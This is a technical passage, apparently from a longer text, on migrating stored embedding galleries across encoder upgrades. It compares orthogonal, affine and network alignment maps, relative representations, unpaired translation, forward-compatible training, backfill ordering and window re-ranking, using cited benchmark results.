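where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes that trace as large as possible. The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any square matrix as an orthogonal matrix times a diagonal matrix with no negative entries times another orthogonal matrix. Applied to ABᵀ, it gives ABᵀ = UΣVᵀ, and then

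tr(RBAᵀ) = tr(RVΣUᵀ) = tr(UᵀRV Σ)

The product UᵀRV is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1. The trace is therefore largest when this product is the identity matrix, which gives

R = UVᵀ

In the cup example, where the new encoder swaps the two coordinates, put the shelf in the first column and the floor in the second:

A = [[1, 0], [0, 1]], B = [[0, 1], [1, 0]], ABᵀ = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]

One decomposition of ABᵀ has U = [[0, 1], [1, 0]] and Σ = V = I, so R = [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. This matrix turns the new embedding of the cup on the shelf, (0, 1), into (1, 0), which matches the stored goal exactly. It turns the new embedding of the cup on the floor into (0, 1), whose similarity to the stored goal is 0.

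The engineers could instead map the stored goal and leave the observations unchanged. Because (Rb) · a = b · (Rᵀa), they get the same similarities by applying Rᵀ once to the stored goal (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). So with a rotation, a backward map on the queries and a forward map on the gallery produce identical rankings. This is not generally true of more flexible maps.

The result depends on correct pairs. If someone mistakenly pairs the old shelf embedding with the new floor embedding and vice versa, the two matrices are equal. The method then returns R = I with zero error, and the robot keeps pursuing the cup on the floor.

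An orthogonal map preserves every angle and distance among the new embeddings, so the new encoder loses no accuracy. In Ricci and colleagues' work on λ-orthogonality, a new image encoder scored 76.62% on a fully re-encoded gallery with or without the map. An orthogonal map can't stretch or shift embeddings, but subtracting each encoder's average embedding before the fit removes any shift between them. If the two encoders' embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, engineers can truncate the longer ones, as Ricci and colleagues did, or use a version of the method that allows a rectangular matrix.

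### Maps that stretch and bend

An affine map, Wx + t, uses any matrix W and adds a fixed vector t, so it can stretch some directions, squeeze others and shift everything. A low-rank affine map builds W from two narrow matrices, W = CDᵀ, each with r columns. With 768-number embeddings and r = 64 it has about 99,000 parameters instead of about 590,000. A small network can bend the space as well. Vejendla's network computes

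g(x) = x + W₂ φ(W₁x + c₁) + c₂

where φ is a nonlinear function and the hidden layer has 256 units. It starts from the embedding itself and adds a correction that can differ from region to region.

| Map | What it preserves | What it can distort |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | All angles and distances | Nothing, but it leaves stretching and shifts uncorrected |
| Affine | Straight lines and parallels | Angles and relative distances |
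| Low-rank affine | Differences along r directions | Items that differ only in other directions become identical |
| Small network | Nothing for certain | Any relation, especially far from the paired samples |

The cup example shows how a perfect fit can hide a distortion. Consider the affine map

g(x₁, x₂) = (1 − x₁, x₁)

The map g sends the new shelf embedding (0, 1) to (1, 0) and the new floor embedding (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it fits both pairs exactly. But it has rank 1 and ignores x₂. If the new encoder maps a broken cup to (0, −1), as far as possible from the cup on the shelf, g sends that to (1, 0) too, and the robot treats a broken cup as a perfect match for its goal. The orthogonal map sends the broken cup to (−1, 0), where its similarity to the goal is −1.

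Real maps also fail on inputs unlike most of the paired samples. Vejendla found that many of the news searches the network map had not fully recovered involved people or companies that were rare in the fitting data, or articles on the border between two topics. Vejendla also simulated an update that applied an affine transformation to the vectors in half of an encyclopedia's categories and a nonlinear one to the rest. A single network recovered 85% of the new encoder's recall, while a separate network for each half recovered 94%.

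### A rotation with some slack

λ-orthogonality regularization, which Ricci and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a compromise between a rotation and an affine map. It fits an affine map but adds a penalty on the matrix W:

L_λ = σ(α(‖WWᵀ − I‖ − λ)) · ‖WWᵀ − I‖

The quantity ‖WWᵀ − I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is zero for an orthogonal matrix and grows as W departs from one. The sigmoid σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and works as a switch. While the departure is well above λ, the switch is on and the penalty pulls W back towards a rotation. Well below λ it is off, and W can adapt freely. The number α sets how abruptly the switch turns. (This λ is a threshold, unlike the loss weight λ in the previous section.)

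Ricci and colleagues tested it on two encoders trained on ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The old encoder was a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, and the new one was a large vision transformer, ViT-L-16. They fitted the maps on photos of birds and checked whether the mapped new encoder still worked on ImageNet.

| Constraint on W | New encoder on birds | New queries, forward-mapped old gallery of birds | Change on ImageNet |
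|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly orthogonal | 71.78% | 66.89% | 0 |
| λ = 12 | 75.44% | 70.72% | +0.03 points |
| None | 78.89% | 62.84% | −3.53 points |

The unconstrained map improved the new encoder most on birds but made it worse elsewhere. With λ = 12, the map kept about half of that improvement with no loss on ImageNet, and also worked best with the old gallery. Ricci and colleagues chose 12 by comparing results like these, and they say other data may need a different value.

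### Describing items by shared anchors

Relative representations avoid fitting a map. Moschella and colleagues choose a set of anchors, items that both encoders have processed, and describe every other item by its similarities to them:

r(x) = (cos(x, anchor₁), cos(x, anchor₂), …, cos(x, anchor_m))

If the anchors are the cup on the shelf and the cup on the floor, the old encoder describes the cup on the shelf as (1, 0), because its vector is identical to the first anchor and at right angles to the second. The new encoder gives the same description because the swap moved the anchors along with everything else. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the space leaves these descriptions unchanged, but shifting it does not. The owner of a gallery can convert it from the stored vectors alone and needs source records only for the anchors. But someone still has to know which anchors correspond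 across the two spaces, and *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) puts this dependence on matched data at the centre of its account of the method.

The word-embedding test described earlier shows that this agreement is only partial. When Moschella and colleagues described words using 300 anchors, a word's closest match in the other model was nearly always the same word. But the overlap score for the sets of ten nearest neighbours was only 0.34 to 0.39, where identical sets score 1.

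They also trained classifiers on one image encoder's relative representations and tested them on another's. A classifier for 20 broad categories scored 91.9 with its own encoder, a vision transformer, and 84.3 with a smaller one. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the score fell from 78.9 to 48.3. Changing the encoder seems to harm fine distinctions more than broad ones, though the two tests also used different photos.

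If there are fewer anchors than dimensions, the similarities discard the part of each vector that is orthogonal to all the anchors. The largest losses in these tests came when the classifier was trained on the only encoder with more dimensions than anchors. Later work, such as *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026), therefore learns the anchors instead of drawing them at random.

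### Translating without pairs

All these methods need some items that both encoders have processed. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, showed that text encoders can sometimes do without. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million embeddings from each of two encoders, computed from different texts, and trains networks that carry vectors from either space into a common one and out again. Four requirements guide the training:

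- Translated embeddings must have the same distribution as real ones, which discriminator networks enforce, as in the adversarial training described earlier.
- A vector that goes into the common space and back to its own space must return unchanged.
- A vector translated to the other space and back must also return unchanged.
- The dot products between embeddings must stay the same after translation.

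Jha and colleagues then translated embeddings of new texts and looked for the right match for each among 8,192 candidates. For encoders built on different base models, the nearest candidate was the right one 82% to 100% of the time, compared with 0% without translation. For encoders built on the same base model, BERT, it was the right one 99% to 100% of the time even without translation, which supports the earlier advice to check what a new encoder was built on.

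This would be impossible in the cup world, because two unlabelled points look the same after a swap. But ordinary English text has crowded and empty regions, and different encoders reproduce this uneven structure closely enough that the map can be recovered from it. Jha and colleagues conclude that text encoders converge on a universal geometry, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion. On medical records, the same translators correctly matched 1% to 60% of texts when the encoders had different base models. For translations between text encoders and CLIP, the range was 0% to 72%. Training is also fragile. The researchers had to pick the best of several runs, and removing any one of the main components they tested cut the success rate from 91% to 0%. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the encoders, the rate was 1%. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) pursues the same aim with linear transformations.

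Vec2vec offers no advantage to an owner who has pairs. It could help an owner who has lost both the old encoder and all the source records, because it needs only the stored vectors and the new encoder's embeddings of similar text. This also makes it a privacy risk. Jha and colleagues translated stored embeddings into a known space and recovered information from up to 80% of a sample of company emails, so deleting source records does not make the stored vectors anonymous.

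### Two verdicts on backward maps

Vejendla reports the most encouraging results for backward maps. For text, Vejendla upgraded a small encoder, MiniLM, to a larger one, MPNet, with a million-item gallery for each of three collections: news, encyclopedia entries and short emotional messages. For images, Vejendla upgraded a CLIP model on a million images. The table shows each map's recall at 10 (the share of the right items that appear in the top ten) as a percentage of the recall from full re-encoding.

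| Update | No map | Rotation | Low-rank affine | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to MPNet, news | 65.2% | 97.4% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| MiniLM to MPNet, encyclopedia | 58.9% | 96.8% | 97.9% | 99.0% |
| MiniLM to MPNet, emotion | 72.3% | 95.3% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| CLIP, smaller to larger | 63.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 97.8% |
| GloVe to MPNet, news | 21.3% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% |

In Vejendla's summary, mapping recovers 95–99% of the recall of full re-encoding for ordinary upgrades. The last row is a deliberately hard case, in which the old system averaged word vectors. With only 5,000 pairs, the network map recovered more than 97% on the news collection.

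A year later, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, argued that such percentages use the wrong yardstick. The owner can always leave the old encoder running, at no cost, so a map is worth installing only if it beats the old encoder. In the notation used earlier, the share of the new encoder's accuracy that a map has to recover is

break-even = M(old, old) / M(new, new)

Zhao and colleagues tested this mostly on a million web passages, with questions for which people had marked the relevant passages. In one typical upgrade, from MiniLM to an encoder called bge-base, the old encoder had a recall at 10 of 0.8335 and the new one 0.8805, so the break-even is 0.8335 / 0.8805, or 94.7%. They tried five kinds of map: a rotation, a full affine map, low-rank maps with r = 64 and r = 128, and a small network. The best recovered about 64% of the new encoder's recall, or roughly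 0.56, so an owner who installed it would have a much worse search engine than before the upgrade.

| Update | Old encoder | New encoder | Break-even | Best map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 0.8335 | 0.8805 | 94.7% | 64% |
| bge-small to bge-base | 0.8652 | 0.8805 | 98.3% | 78% |
| MiniLM to Qwen3 8B | 0.8335 | 0.9069 | 91.9% | 74% |
| bge-base to Qwen3 8B | 0.8805 | 0.9069 | 97.1% | 86% |
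| Qwen3 0.6B to Qwen3 8B | 0.865 | 0.9069 | 95.4% | 96% |

Across the 12 genuine upgrades in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments, the break-even ranged from 91.9% to 99.2%. It is highest when the old encoder is nearly as good as the new one, because the map then has almost no room for error. They compared the kinds of map on 15 pairs of encoders, and only on the pair in the last row did a map beat the old encoder. That pair is Qwen3 0.6B and 8B, two sizes of the same language-model-based encoder. The best map beat the 0.6B encoder by 0.0044, which is about 11% of the available improvement and less than the 0.005 they had set in advance as the smallest difference that counts. On the other 14 pairs, the best map scored 0.012 to 0.404 below the old encoder.

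### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as a right answer. Vejendla counted the ten items nearest to the query in the new encoder's space as correct. This makes the new encoder right by definition, so the score measures how closely the mapped search agrees with it. The score can't show whether the mapped search is better than searching with the old encoder, for which Vejendla doesn't report a score. Zhao and colleagues used human judgements, so either encoder can be wrong.

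This doesn't explain why the results from Vejendla's maps match the new encoder's so closely. A perfect backward map only reproduces the old encoder's query vectors, and the old encoder may rank different items nearest than the new one does. For MiniLM and bge-base, Zhao and colleagues found that 21.5% of the new encoder's top ten results were missing even from the old encoder's top 50. On that data, a map that imitated the old encoder perfectly would score at most 78.5% by Vejendla's measure. To reach 99%, the nearest neighbours from MiniLM and MPNet would have to overlap much more than those from MiniLM and bge-base, or the map would have to do better than imitate the old encoder.

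The data may account for some of this. Vejendla's queries were whole documents like those in the gallery, whereas Zhao and colleagues used questions, which look quite different from the passages that answer them. Zhao and colleagues also fitted maps on pairs of queries, and on queries and documents together, and their table shows the best of the three, so fitting the map only on documents is not the whole explanation. With r = 64, Vejendla's low-rank map did better than a rotation, but on MiniLM to bge-base, a map of the same rank recovered 25% of the new encoder's recall, while the rotation recovered 47%. This may be because finding neighbours among news articles depends on a few broad topics, which 64 directions can capture, while finding the one passage that answers a question needs finer detail.

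Vejendla reports a puzzling result: without a map, searches kept 59% to 72% of the recall in the ordinary upgrades. In the experiments described earlier, independently trained encoders scored close to zero without a map, and so did Jha and colleagues' encoders with different base models. MiniLM and MPNet embeddings also differ in length (384 and 768 numbers), and Vejendla does not explain how the unmapped comparison worked. The high recall without a map suggests that this test was unusually easy, so I would put more weight on Zhao and colleagues' results for search with real questions.

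Even if the 95–99% figure is accurate, it may not be enough. For an upgrade between two encoders for computer code, Zhao and colleagues' rotation recovered 98.0% of the new encoder's recall, which is within Vejendla's range. But the old encoder already reached 99.9%, so the map made the search worse. Vejendla presents the map as a temporary measure until the owner re-encodes the gallery, and Zhao and colleagues agree that reuse only postpones that work if the old gallery must eventually be replaced. Even a temporary map is no use, though, if it performs worse than the old encoder.

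### Where backward maps beat the old encoder

Backward maps do better in some image searches. Ricci and colleagues fitted orthogonal maps between image encoders and measured how often the top result was right on ImageNet. The last column is the update gain defined earlier.

| Update | Old encoder alone | Mapped queries, old gallery | New encoder alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ViT-L-16 | 55.62% | 65.54% | 76.62% | 47% |
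| DenseNet-121 to EfficientNet-B3 | 62.02% | 67.23% | 71.60% | 54% |
| ResNet-18 to DINOv2 | 55.62% | 58.73% | 71.92% | 19% |
| ResNet-34, trained on 500 classes, to the same network trained on 1,000 | 43.56% | 43.94% | 61.61% | 2% |
| ResNet-18 to CLIP | 55.62% | 30.02% | 44.29% | – |

Four of the five maps pass the cross-test, one of them barely. In the fifth case, the "new" encoder was worse at this task than the old one, so even a full backfill would have lowered accuracy.

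Part of the explanation may be that Ricci and colleagues fitted their maps using class labels as well as squared error. But squared error alone still gave 62.75% on the first update in the table, well above the old encoder. The task probably matters more, because any photo of the right class counts as correct in these tests, so a query only has to land near the centre of its class. The rotation preserves a better encoder's tighter clusters, so the mapped query can lie closer to that centre than the old query did, as in the r_new × r_old × cos θ formula. When a question has only one right passage, there is no cluster of correct answers for the query to land near.

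The labels matter more for finer distinctions. When Ricci and colleagues fitted the backward map on the bird photos with squared error alone, it scored 45.80%, barely above the old encoder's 44.82%. With the labels, it scored 60.64%. An owner with labelled examples of the distinctions that matter should therefore use them in the fit.

### Moving the gallery instead of the query

A forward map converts the stored vectors into the new space, so the new encoder's queries need no conversion. The choice between a forward and a backward map doesn't affect the rankings if the map is a rotation, but it can change them a lot if the map is more flexible. A perfect backward map reproduces the old encoder's results, while a perfect forward map would reproduce the new encoder's. No forward map can be perfect if the old encoder discarded information that the new one keeps, because two photos with the same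 old embedding will still have the same embedding after any conversion.

When Ricci and colleagues updated from ResNet-18 to ViT-L-16, new queries scored 73.53% on a forward-mapped gallery and 65.54% when mapped backward to search the untouched gallery. *Embedding-Converter* (Yoon and Arık, 2025) reports a similar advantage for text. Its forward map is a four-layer network with about 35 million parameters, trained on texts from 14 public search collections. The network is trained to match each converted vector to its target and to keep the right distances between random pairs of texts and between each text and its 100 nearest neighbours.

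They tested it on 13 of those collections with nDCG, a ranking score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top positions. In an update between two versions of Google's Gecko encoder, the old encoder averaged 0.5067, the converted gallery 0.5362 and full re-encoding 0.5609. Conversion therefore delivered about 54% of the available improvement. In an update from an OpenAI encoder to the newer Gecko, it delivered about 26%. Both conversions also beat the old encoder on average on 12 collections the network had not seen in training.

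Some failures are again not visible in the average. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from more than one passage, the converted Gecko gallery scored 0.5923 and the old encoder 0.6248, so keeping the old encoder would have been better for that collection. Yoon and Arık also ran the conversion in reverse, from the newer Gecko's space to the older one's. This scored 0.5032, slightly below the older encoder's own 0.5067, as one would expect when the old space is the target.

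These results don't contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who compared maps that send new queries into the old space. They suggest that an owner who can rewrite the stored vectors should try a forward map first. Yoon and Arık estimate that converting a billion passages to the newer Gecko's space would cost about $75 and take 15 hours, against about $20,000 and 2,200 hours to re-encode them through Google's service. An owner can also use a converted gallery to predict whether the new encoder will beat the old one. With the converted OpenAI gallery, this prediction was correct on 11 of the 13 collections.

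### Can a similarity score replace the test?

It would be convenient to compare the two spaces and predict from one number whether a map will work. One candidate is the Procrustes residual, the error left after the best rotation. Zhao and colleagues turn it into a compatibility score,

κ = 1 − ‖RB − A‖ / ‖A‖

which is 1 for a perfect fit and can be negative for a very bad one. They compute it on documents that they did not use to fit R. Another candidate is CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the pattern of similarities between items in one space with the pattern in the other and needs no fitted map.

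Within one collection of texts, each score correlated with the rotation's recall at about 0.75 across ten pairs of text encoders. An engineer choosing between several new encoders for the same gallery could use either score to rule out the least promising.

Neither gives a threshold that carries over to other data. MiniLM and bge-base have a κ of 0.037, and the rotation recovered 47% of the new encoder's recall. The two code encoders have a lower κ, −0.029, but the rotation recovered 98%. When Zhao and colleagues added the code pairs to the text pairs, the correlation for CKA fell from 0.75 to −0.19. The highest κ among the real upgrades and near-upgrades they tested was 0.44, from bge-base to e5-base. Even for that pair, the rotation gave a recall of 0.7632, below the old encoder's 0.8805.

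Average cosine similarity between mapped vectors and their targets can also mislead. In one of Jha and colleagues' translations of medical records, the average was 0.82, but the nearest candidate was the right one only 1% of the time. Medical records resemble each other, so a translated vector can be close to its target but even closer to hundreds of other records. When a gallery contains near-duplicates, or a robot has to tell a cup on a shelf from one at the shelf's edge, closeness to the target matters less than whether the wrong items are farther away.

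The dependable way to test a map is to run the search with it. The engineer compares the mapped search with the old encoder alone on the same judged queries, and estimates the new encoder's accuracy from a re-encoded sample. The queries should include the rare cases that matter most, because a map fitted to the whole gallery is least reliable for them. If no map beats the old encoder, the owner can keep the old encoder running and re-encode the source records, provided they still exist.

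## Keeping the original data and re-encoding it

No alignment map can restore what the old encoder discarded. *Forward Compatible Training for Large-Scale Embedding Retrieval Systems* (Ramanujan, Vasu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with coloured shapes. Suppose an encoder is trained to tell red objects from blue ones. It needs only colour, so it ignores shape and gives a blue circle and a blue square the same embedding. If the next encoder must also distinguish shapes, no map from the old embeddings can separate the circle from the square. The owner needs either the original images or extra information saved with each embedding.

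### Saving extra information for the next encoder

Ramanujan and colleagues save a second vector with each embedding, which they call side-information. In the example above, the ideal side-information is the object's shape. Their method, forward-compatible training, prepares for an update before anyone knows what the next encoder will be:

1. While training the old encoder, the engineers train a second network on the same data without using the class labels. It learns to give two altered copies of one image similar vectors and different images dissimilar ones, so it can't ignore shape just because the current task does.
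2. For each image x that enters the gallery, the system stores both the old embedding, old(x), and the side-information, side(x).
3. When a new encoder arrives, the engineers fit a forward map h that predicts the new embedding from the two stored vectors. They minimise ‖h(old(x), side(x)) − new(x)‖² over the new training set.
4. The system applies h to the whole gallery, and new queries search the result.

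The new encoder's training doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. Ramanujan and colleagues tested the method on three updates in which the old encoder had been trained on only some of the classes. For objects (ImageNet) and scenes (Places), both encoders were 50-layer networks. For faces (VGGFace2), a 50-layer network replaced an 18-layer one. The table shows how often the top result was right.

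| Update | Old encoder alone | New queries, influence loss | New queries, forward map only | New queries, map and side-information | New encoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 500 to 1,000 classes | 46.5% | 46.9% | 61.8% | 65.0% | 68.1% |
| Places, 182 to 365 classes | 29.6% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 35.8% | 37.0% |
| VGGFace2, 863 to 8,631 people | 84.0% | 84.2% | 91.5% | 92.5% | 96.6% |

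Forward-compatible training beats the influence loss by 18.1, 5.4 and 8.3 points. But converting the gallery with the forward map alone accounts for 14.9, 4.4 and 7.3 of those points, and the side-information adds only 1 to 3. The influence loss also did unusually badly here. On ImageNet, its encoder was about as good as the unconstrained one on the 500 classes the old encoder was trained on, but about 6 points worse on the rest.

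The value of side-information depends on what it contains. On ImageNet, widening the old embedding from 128 to 256 numbers added 0.2 points to the forward map's score, and so did side-information from an autoencoder. A second training run of the old encoder added 1.7 points, and the label-free network added 3.2. The label-free network was worse than the old encoder when used for search by itself (35.4% correct, compared with 46.5%), but a map from its vectors alone reached 63.2%, better than a map from the old embeddings alone. The vectors that work best for the current task are therefore not necessarily the best ones to keep for the next encoder. Side-information can also be small, since a version with 16 bytes per image still gave 64.1%.

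*Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2023) found a larger effect during a gradual backfill. On ImageNet, the method achieved 62% of the available improvement in mean average precision with side-information and 28% without it. On photos of pedestrians, it achieved 25% either way, probably because the side-information came from a network trained on ImageNet.

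An owner who did not save side-information when the items came in can compute it later only from the originals, and could run the new encoder on those instead. Even with side-information, the converted galleries in the table score 1 to 4 points below the new encoder alone, and only re-encoding reliably closes that gap.

### Which items to re-encode first

The simplest way to backfill is to build a second gallery in the background and switch when it is complete. Until then, users get no benefit from the new encoder. If the owner replaces vectors in the live gallery, search results can get worse before they improve. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) reports that when the gallery for an image-to-caption search was re-encoded in random order, results were worse than the old system's until about half the captions had new vectors.

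Jaeckle, Faghri and colleagues (2023), in *FastFill*, therefore judge an update by its average accuracy over the whole transition:

average accuracy = ∫₀¹ M(α) dα

M(α) is the accuracy of new queries when a fraction α of the gallery has new embeddings. If accuracy stays at 50% until a final jump to 70%, it averages 50% over the update, whereas if it rises evenly from 50% to 70%, it averages 60%.

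FastFill converts the whole gallery with a forward map, then replaces the converted vectors with embeddings computed by the new encoder, starting with those estimated to be least accurate. Jaeckle and colleagues train the map on squared error plus the loss of the new encoder's classifier on the converted vectors. Squared error depends only on the size of a conversion error, so the classifier term adds a penalty for errors that move an item towards the wrong class, where it could outrank correct results.

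Ideally, the system would re-encode the items with the largest conversion errors first, but it can't measure an item's error without its new embedding. So the map has an additional output, σ², which predicts the error from the stored vector. Training minimises the average of

ℓ / σ² + c log σ²

where ℓ is an item's conversion loss and c is a constant. For a given ℓ, this expression is smallest when σ² = ℓ / c. A large σ² reduces the penalty for a bad conversion but makes the logarithm larger, so the network does best by giving a large σ² only to items that it expects to convert badly.

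On the ImageNet update from 500 to 1,000 classes, mean average precision over the transition was 44.8% with FastFill and 40.5% with Ramanujan and colleagues' map, used without side-information and with a random order. FastFill's map with a random order gave 42.1%, so the order accounts for more than half of the improvement. But when Jaeckle and colleagues trained the map with the classifier term alone, ordering by σ² lowered the result to 27.6%, from 39.5% with a random order.

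The order of re-encoding matters most for groups that the old encoder handled badly. Jaeckle and colleagues trained an old face encoder on 500 men and 50 women, and it was correct on 90.6% of searches for men and 68.7% of searches for women. The new encoder, trained on equal numbers, reduced the gap from 21.9 points to 1.2. Converting the gallery with FastFill's map reduced it to 9.4 points. Re-encoding the first quarter of the images then brought it down to the new encoder's level, because sorting by σ² had placed the women's photos near the front. With the older map and a random order, the gap did not reach that level until the whole gallery had been re-encoded.

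Ricci and colleagues use a simpler order. They compute the average converted vector of each class and re-encode the items farthest from their class average first. In the update from ResNet-18 to ViT-L-16, the average accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 75.1% for FastFill, and the gallery matched the new encoder's accuracy with less than half of it re-encoded. Ricci and colleagues also used a different map, so the comparison doesn't show how much the order contributed. Their order requires a class label for every item, which many galleries lack. FastFill doesn't require these labels, but it has no rule for deciding when enough of the gallery has been re-encoded.

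### Searching two galleries at once

Seo and colleagues keep old and new vectors in separate galleries. Each item stays in the old gallery until the new encoder has processed it, then moves to the new one. Both encoders embed the query, and the system searches each gallery with the matching query vector and merges the two lists of results by distance. No search compares vectors from different encoders, so the encoders don't have to be compatible. Accuracy on ImageNet and Places rose steadily through the backfill without any extra training.

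Merging assumes, however, that a given distance means the same in both spaces. Wang and colleagues tested this by using captions to search for images. In two updates between Qwen encoders, merging averaged 64.9% over the backfill, compared with about 61% for the old system. In an update from CLIP to Qwen, it averaged 45.1%, below the old system's 50.1%. FastFill, adapted to the same task, had the same problem and averaged 43.7% while the new encoder re-encoded the converted gallery.

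Wang and colleagues correct this by calibrating the scores. They use development queries with known answers to fit one function per encoder version, which converts raw similarity into estimated relevance. The function never decreases, so it leaves the order within each version unchanged and affects only comparisons between versions. In the update from CLIP to Qwen, calibration raised the average from 45.1% to 58.7% for merging and from 43.7% to 62.5% for FastFill. Across 13 methods and three updates, it raised the average in 33 of 39 cases and lowered it in the other six. Every stored vector needs a version label so that the system can apply the right function.

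Seo and colleagues instead train for distances that are comparable across the old and new galleries. A small backward map converts the new query to the old space, which avoids running the old encoder on every query. The loss requires correct matches in each gallery to be closer to the query than wrong items in either gallery. They also train an extra layer on top of the new encoder. On ImageNet, mean average precision over the whole backfill was 53.4%, above the unmodified new encoder's 51.3%, but the top result was correct less often (68.1% against 70.3%).

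An owner who can train encoders can use RELAY, Wang and colleagues' own method, which first trains a new query encoder to search the old gallery, then freezes it and trains the new image encoder to match. One query vector therefore works with both old and new image embeddings. In an update from a smaller Qwen encoder to a larger one, accuracy rose from 61% to 69.7% before any images were re-encoded, and it never fell below 69.5% during the backfill. Training the query encoder further at the end brought accuracy to 75.57%, compared with 75.58% for an encoder pair trained with no compatibility constraint.

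### Reuse postpones the work

Zhao and colleagues, who found that almost no backward map beat the old encoder, also asked how much re-encoding the various shortcuts save. They concluded that the shortcuts save none if the update has to finish. The owner can retire the old gallery only when every item has a new embedding, so for N items every method eventually runs the new encoder N times. This follows from the requirement to finish, not from an experiment. The methods affect when the owner does this work and how good the search is in the meantime.

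The method that did best in most of their tests is window re-ranking:

1. The old encoder embeds the query, and the old gallery returns the closest 50 documents, say. This is the window.
2. The new encoder embeds the query and any documents in the window that don't yet have a new embedding. The system stores these embeddings.
3. The new encoder ranks the documents in the window, and the user sees the top ten.
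4. A background job re-encodes the rest of the gallery.

Zhao and colleagues tested this on the same million web passages as the maps. In the update from MiniLM to bge-base, the old encoder's recall was 0.047 below the new one's. Window re-ranking came within 0.0023 of the new encoder's recall and had re-encoded 26.4% of the passages by the end of the test queries. A plain background rebuild had processed 3% by then and was still returning the old encoder's results.

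The owner can work out this price in advance from the old gallery, by counting how many different documents appear in the windows of typical queries. There is also an upper limit that needs no search at all. For m queries with windows of K documents each, the expected share of the gallery that needs encoding is at most

1 − (1 − K/N)^m

With 6,980 queries, K = 50 and N = 1,000,000, the limit is 29.5%. The measured share was 25% to 27% because some passages appear in many windows. This result applies only to this test. With the same queries and 8.8 million passages, the windows covered 3.75% of the gallery. On a collection of 45,773 computer functions with 43,730 queries, windows of 25 covered all but 12 functions, so there was almost nothing to postpone.

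A smaller window means re-encoding fewer documents, but it can miss some that the new encoder would have found. With K = 25, the system re-encoded about 15% of the million passages, but the loss of recall in the MiniLM update rose to 0.0102. Larger galleries need larger windows. When Zhao and colleagues re-ranked only the window from the full 8.8 million passages, the loss was 0.0223 at K = 25 and 0.0078 at K = 50. Re-encoding during a query also makes users wait longer. At K = 50, the new encoder had to process about 37 documents per query on average. Encoding a full window of 50 took 31 to 187 milliseconds on one graphics card, plus up to 665 more if the query had to wait for a background batch.

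An owner willing to keep the old gallery and encoder running indefinitely can skip the background job, so documents that nobody searches for never need new embeddings. Zhao and colleagues exclude this option from their comparison because the update never finishes. Other owners who re-encode a sample to measure the new encoder's accuracy can reuse those embeddings in the gallery if they go ahead with the update.

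### A billion items and a few hundred

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) reports that encoding 138 million documents took more than 10 hours on a machine with eight H200 graphics processors, and that OpenAI's two embedding models cost $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens (words or pieces of words). The table gives rough estimates based on these figures, assuming 100 tokens per item, 768 numbers per embedding, four bytes per number and the same encoding speed.

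| | One billion text items | 300 text items |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | $2,000 | $0.0006 |
| More expensive model | $13,000 | $0.004 |
| Time on the eight-processor machine | at least 72 hours | about 0.1 seconds |
| Storage for the new embeddings | 3.1 terabytes | 0.9 megabytes |

Items of 1,000 tokens would cost ten times as much. The billion-item estimates are in the same range as Yoon and Arık's $20,000, but their 2,200 hours through Google's service is about three months rather than three days. For an owner who depends on a service, how fast it accepts requests therefore matters as well as its price.

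For images, moving the originals can take longer than encoding them. Sending a billion one-megabyte photos (1,000 terabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second link takes over nine days, though sending 300 of them takes about a quarter of a second.

With a few hundred items, there is little reason to fit a map instead of re-encoding them. Fitting even a rotation of a 768-dimensional space needs at least 768 pairs, which would mean running the new encoder on more items than the collection contains. An agent's handful of stored goals can likewise be re-encoded, provided its developers kept the observations from which they made the goals.

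### What to store

The most important thing to keep is the source record as the system received it. Like an embedding, a thumbnail or text summary has already lost information. For private photos, Ramanujan and colleagues suggest keeping the originals encrypted on a server and the embeddings and side-information on the user's device, where the conversion can run without downloading the photos again. If the owner has to delete the originals, side-information is the best substitute. It should have the same protection as the photos, because it is meant to preserve details that the embedding leaves out, and even ordinary embeddings can reveal private content.

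Each embedding also needs a label with the exact version of its encoder, because a product name is not enough if the provider updates the model under the same name. Where the licence allows, the owner should keep the old encoder's weights, because without them nobody can embed a new test case in the old space.

The label should point to a record of the preprocessing, since the same weights can give different embeddings if the input arrives differently. For text encoders, Zhao and colleagues fix the following for every model:

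- the prompt, which is any instruction added to the text
- the pooling, which is how the encoder combines the vectors for individual tokens into one
- the side on which it pads short texts
- whether it adds an end marker
- the model revision

For images, the equivalent settings are the crop, the size and the scaling of pixel values. To check that the recorded settings are complete, an engineer can re-encode a few source items with the old encoder and compare the results with the stored embeddings. Each pair should have a cosine similarity of 1, apart from rounding error.

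Finally, the owner should choose a fixed set of source records to run through every encoder version. The owner can use the paired embeddings to fit a map between versions, and should hold some out to test it. A random sample of the gallery will contain few rare cases, so the owner should deliberately add those and near misses. For the household robot, the set would include the cup on the shelf, the cup on the floor, a broken cup on the shelf and a cup at the shelf's edge.

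## Keeping compatibility through many successive updates

If an owner updates an encoder ten times and never re-encodes the gallery, embeddings from the first encoder must work with queries from the eleventh. Each new encoder may have passed a cross-test against its predecessor, but such tests can miss a small loss that recurs at each update. If items entered the gallery at different times, all 55 pairs of a newer and an older encoder matter.

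### From three versions to thirty-one

Shen and colleagues trained three face encoders in sequence, on a quarter, half and all of their data. They used the influence loss to tie the second encoder to the first and the third to the second, but never trained the third against the first. The table shows the share of people identified in face search.

| Gallery | Queries from the first encoder | From the second | From the third |
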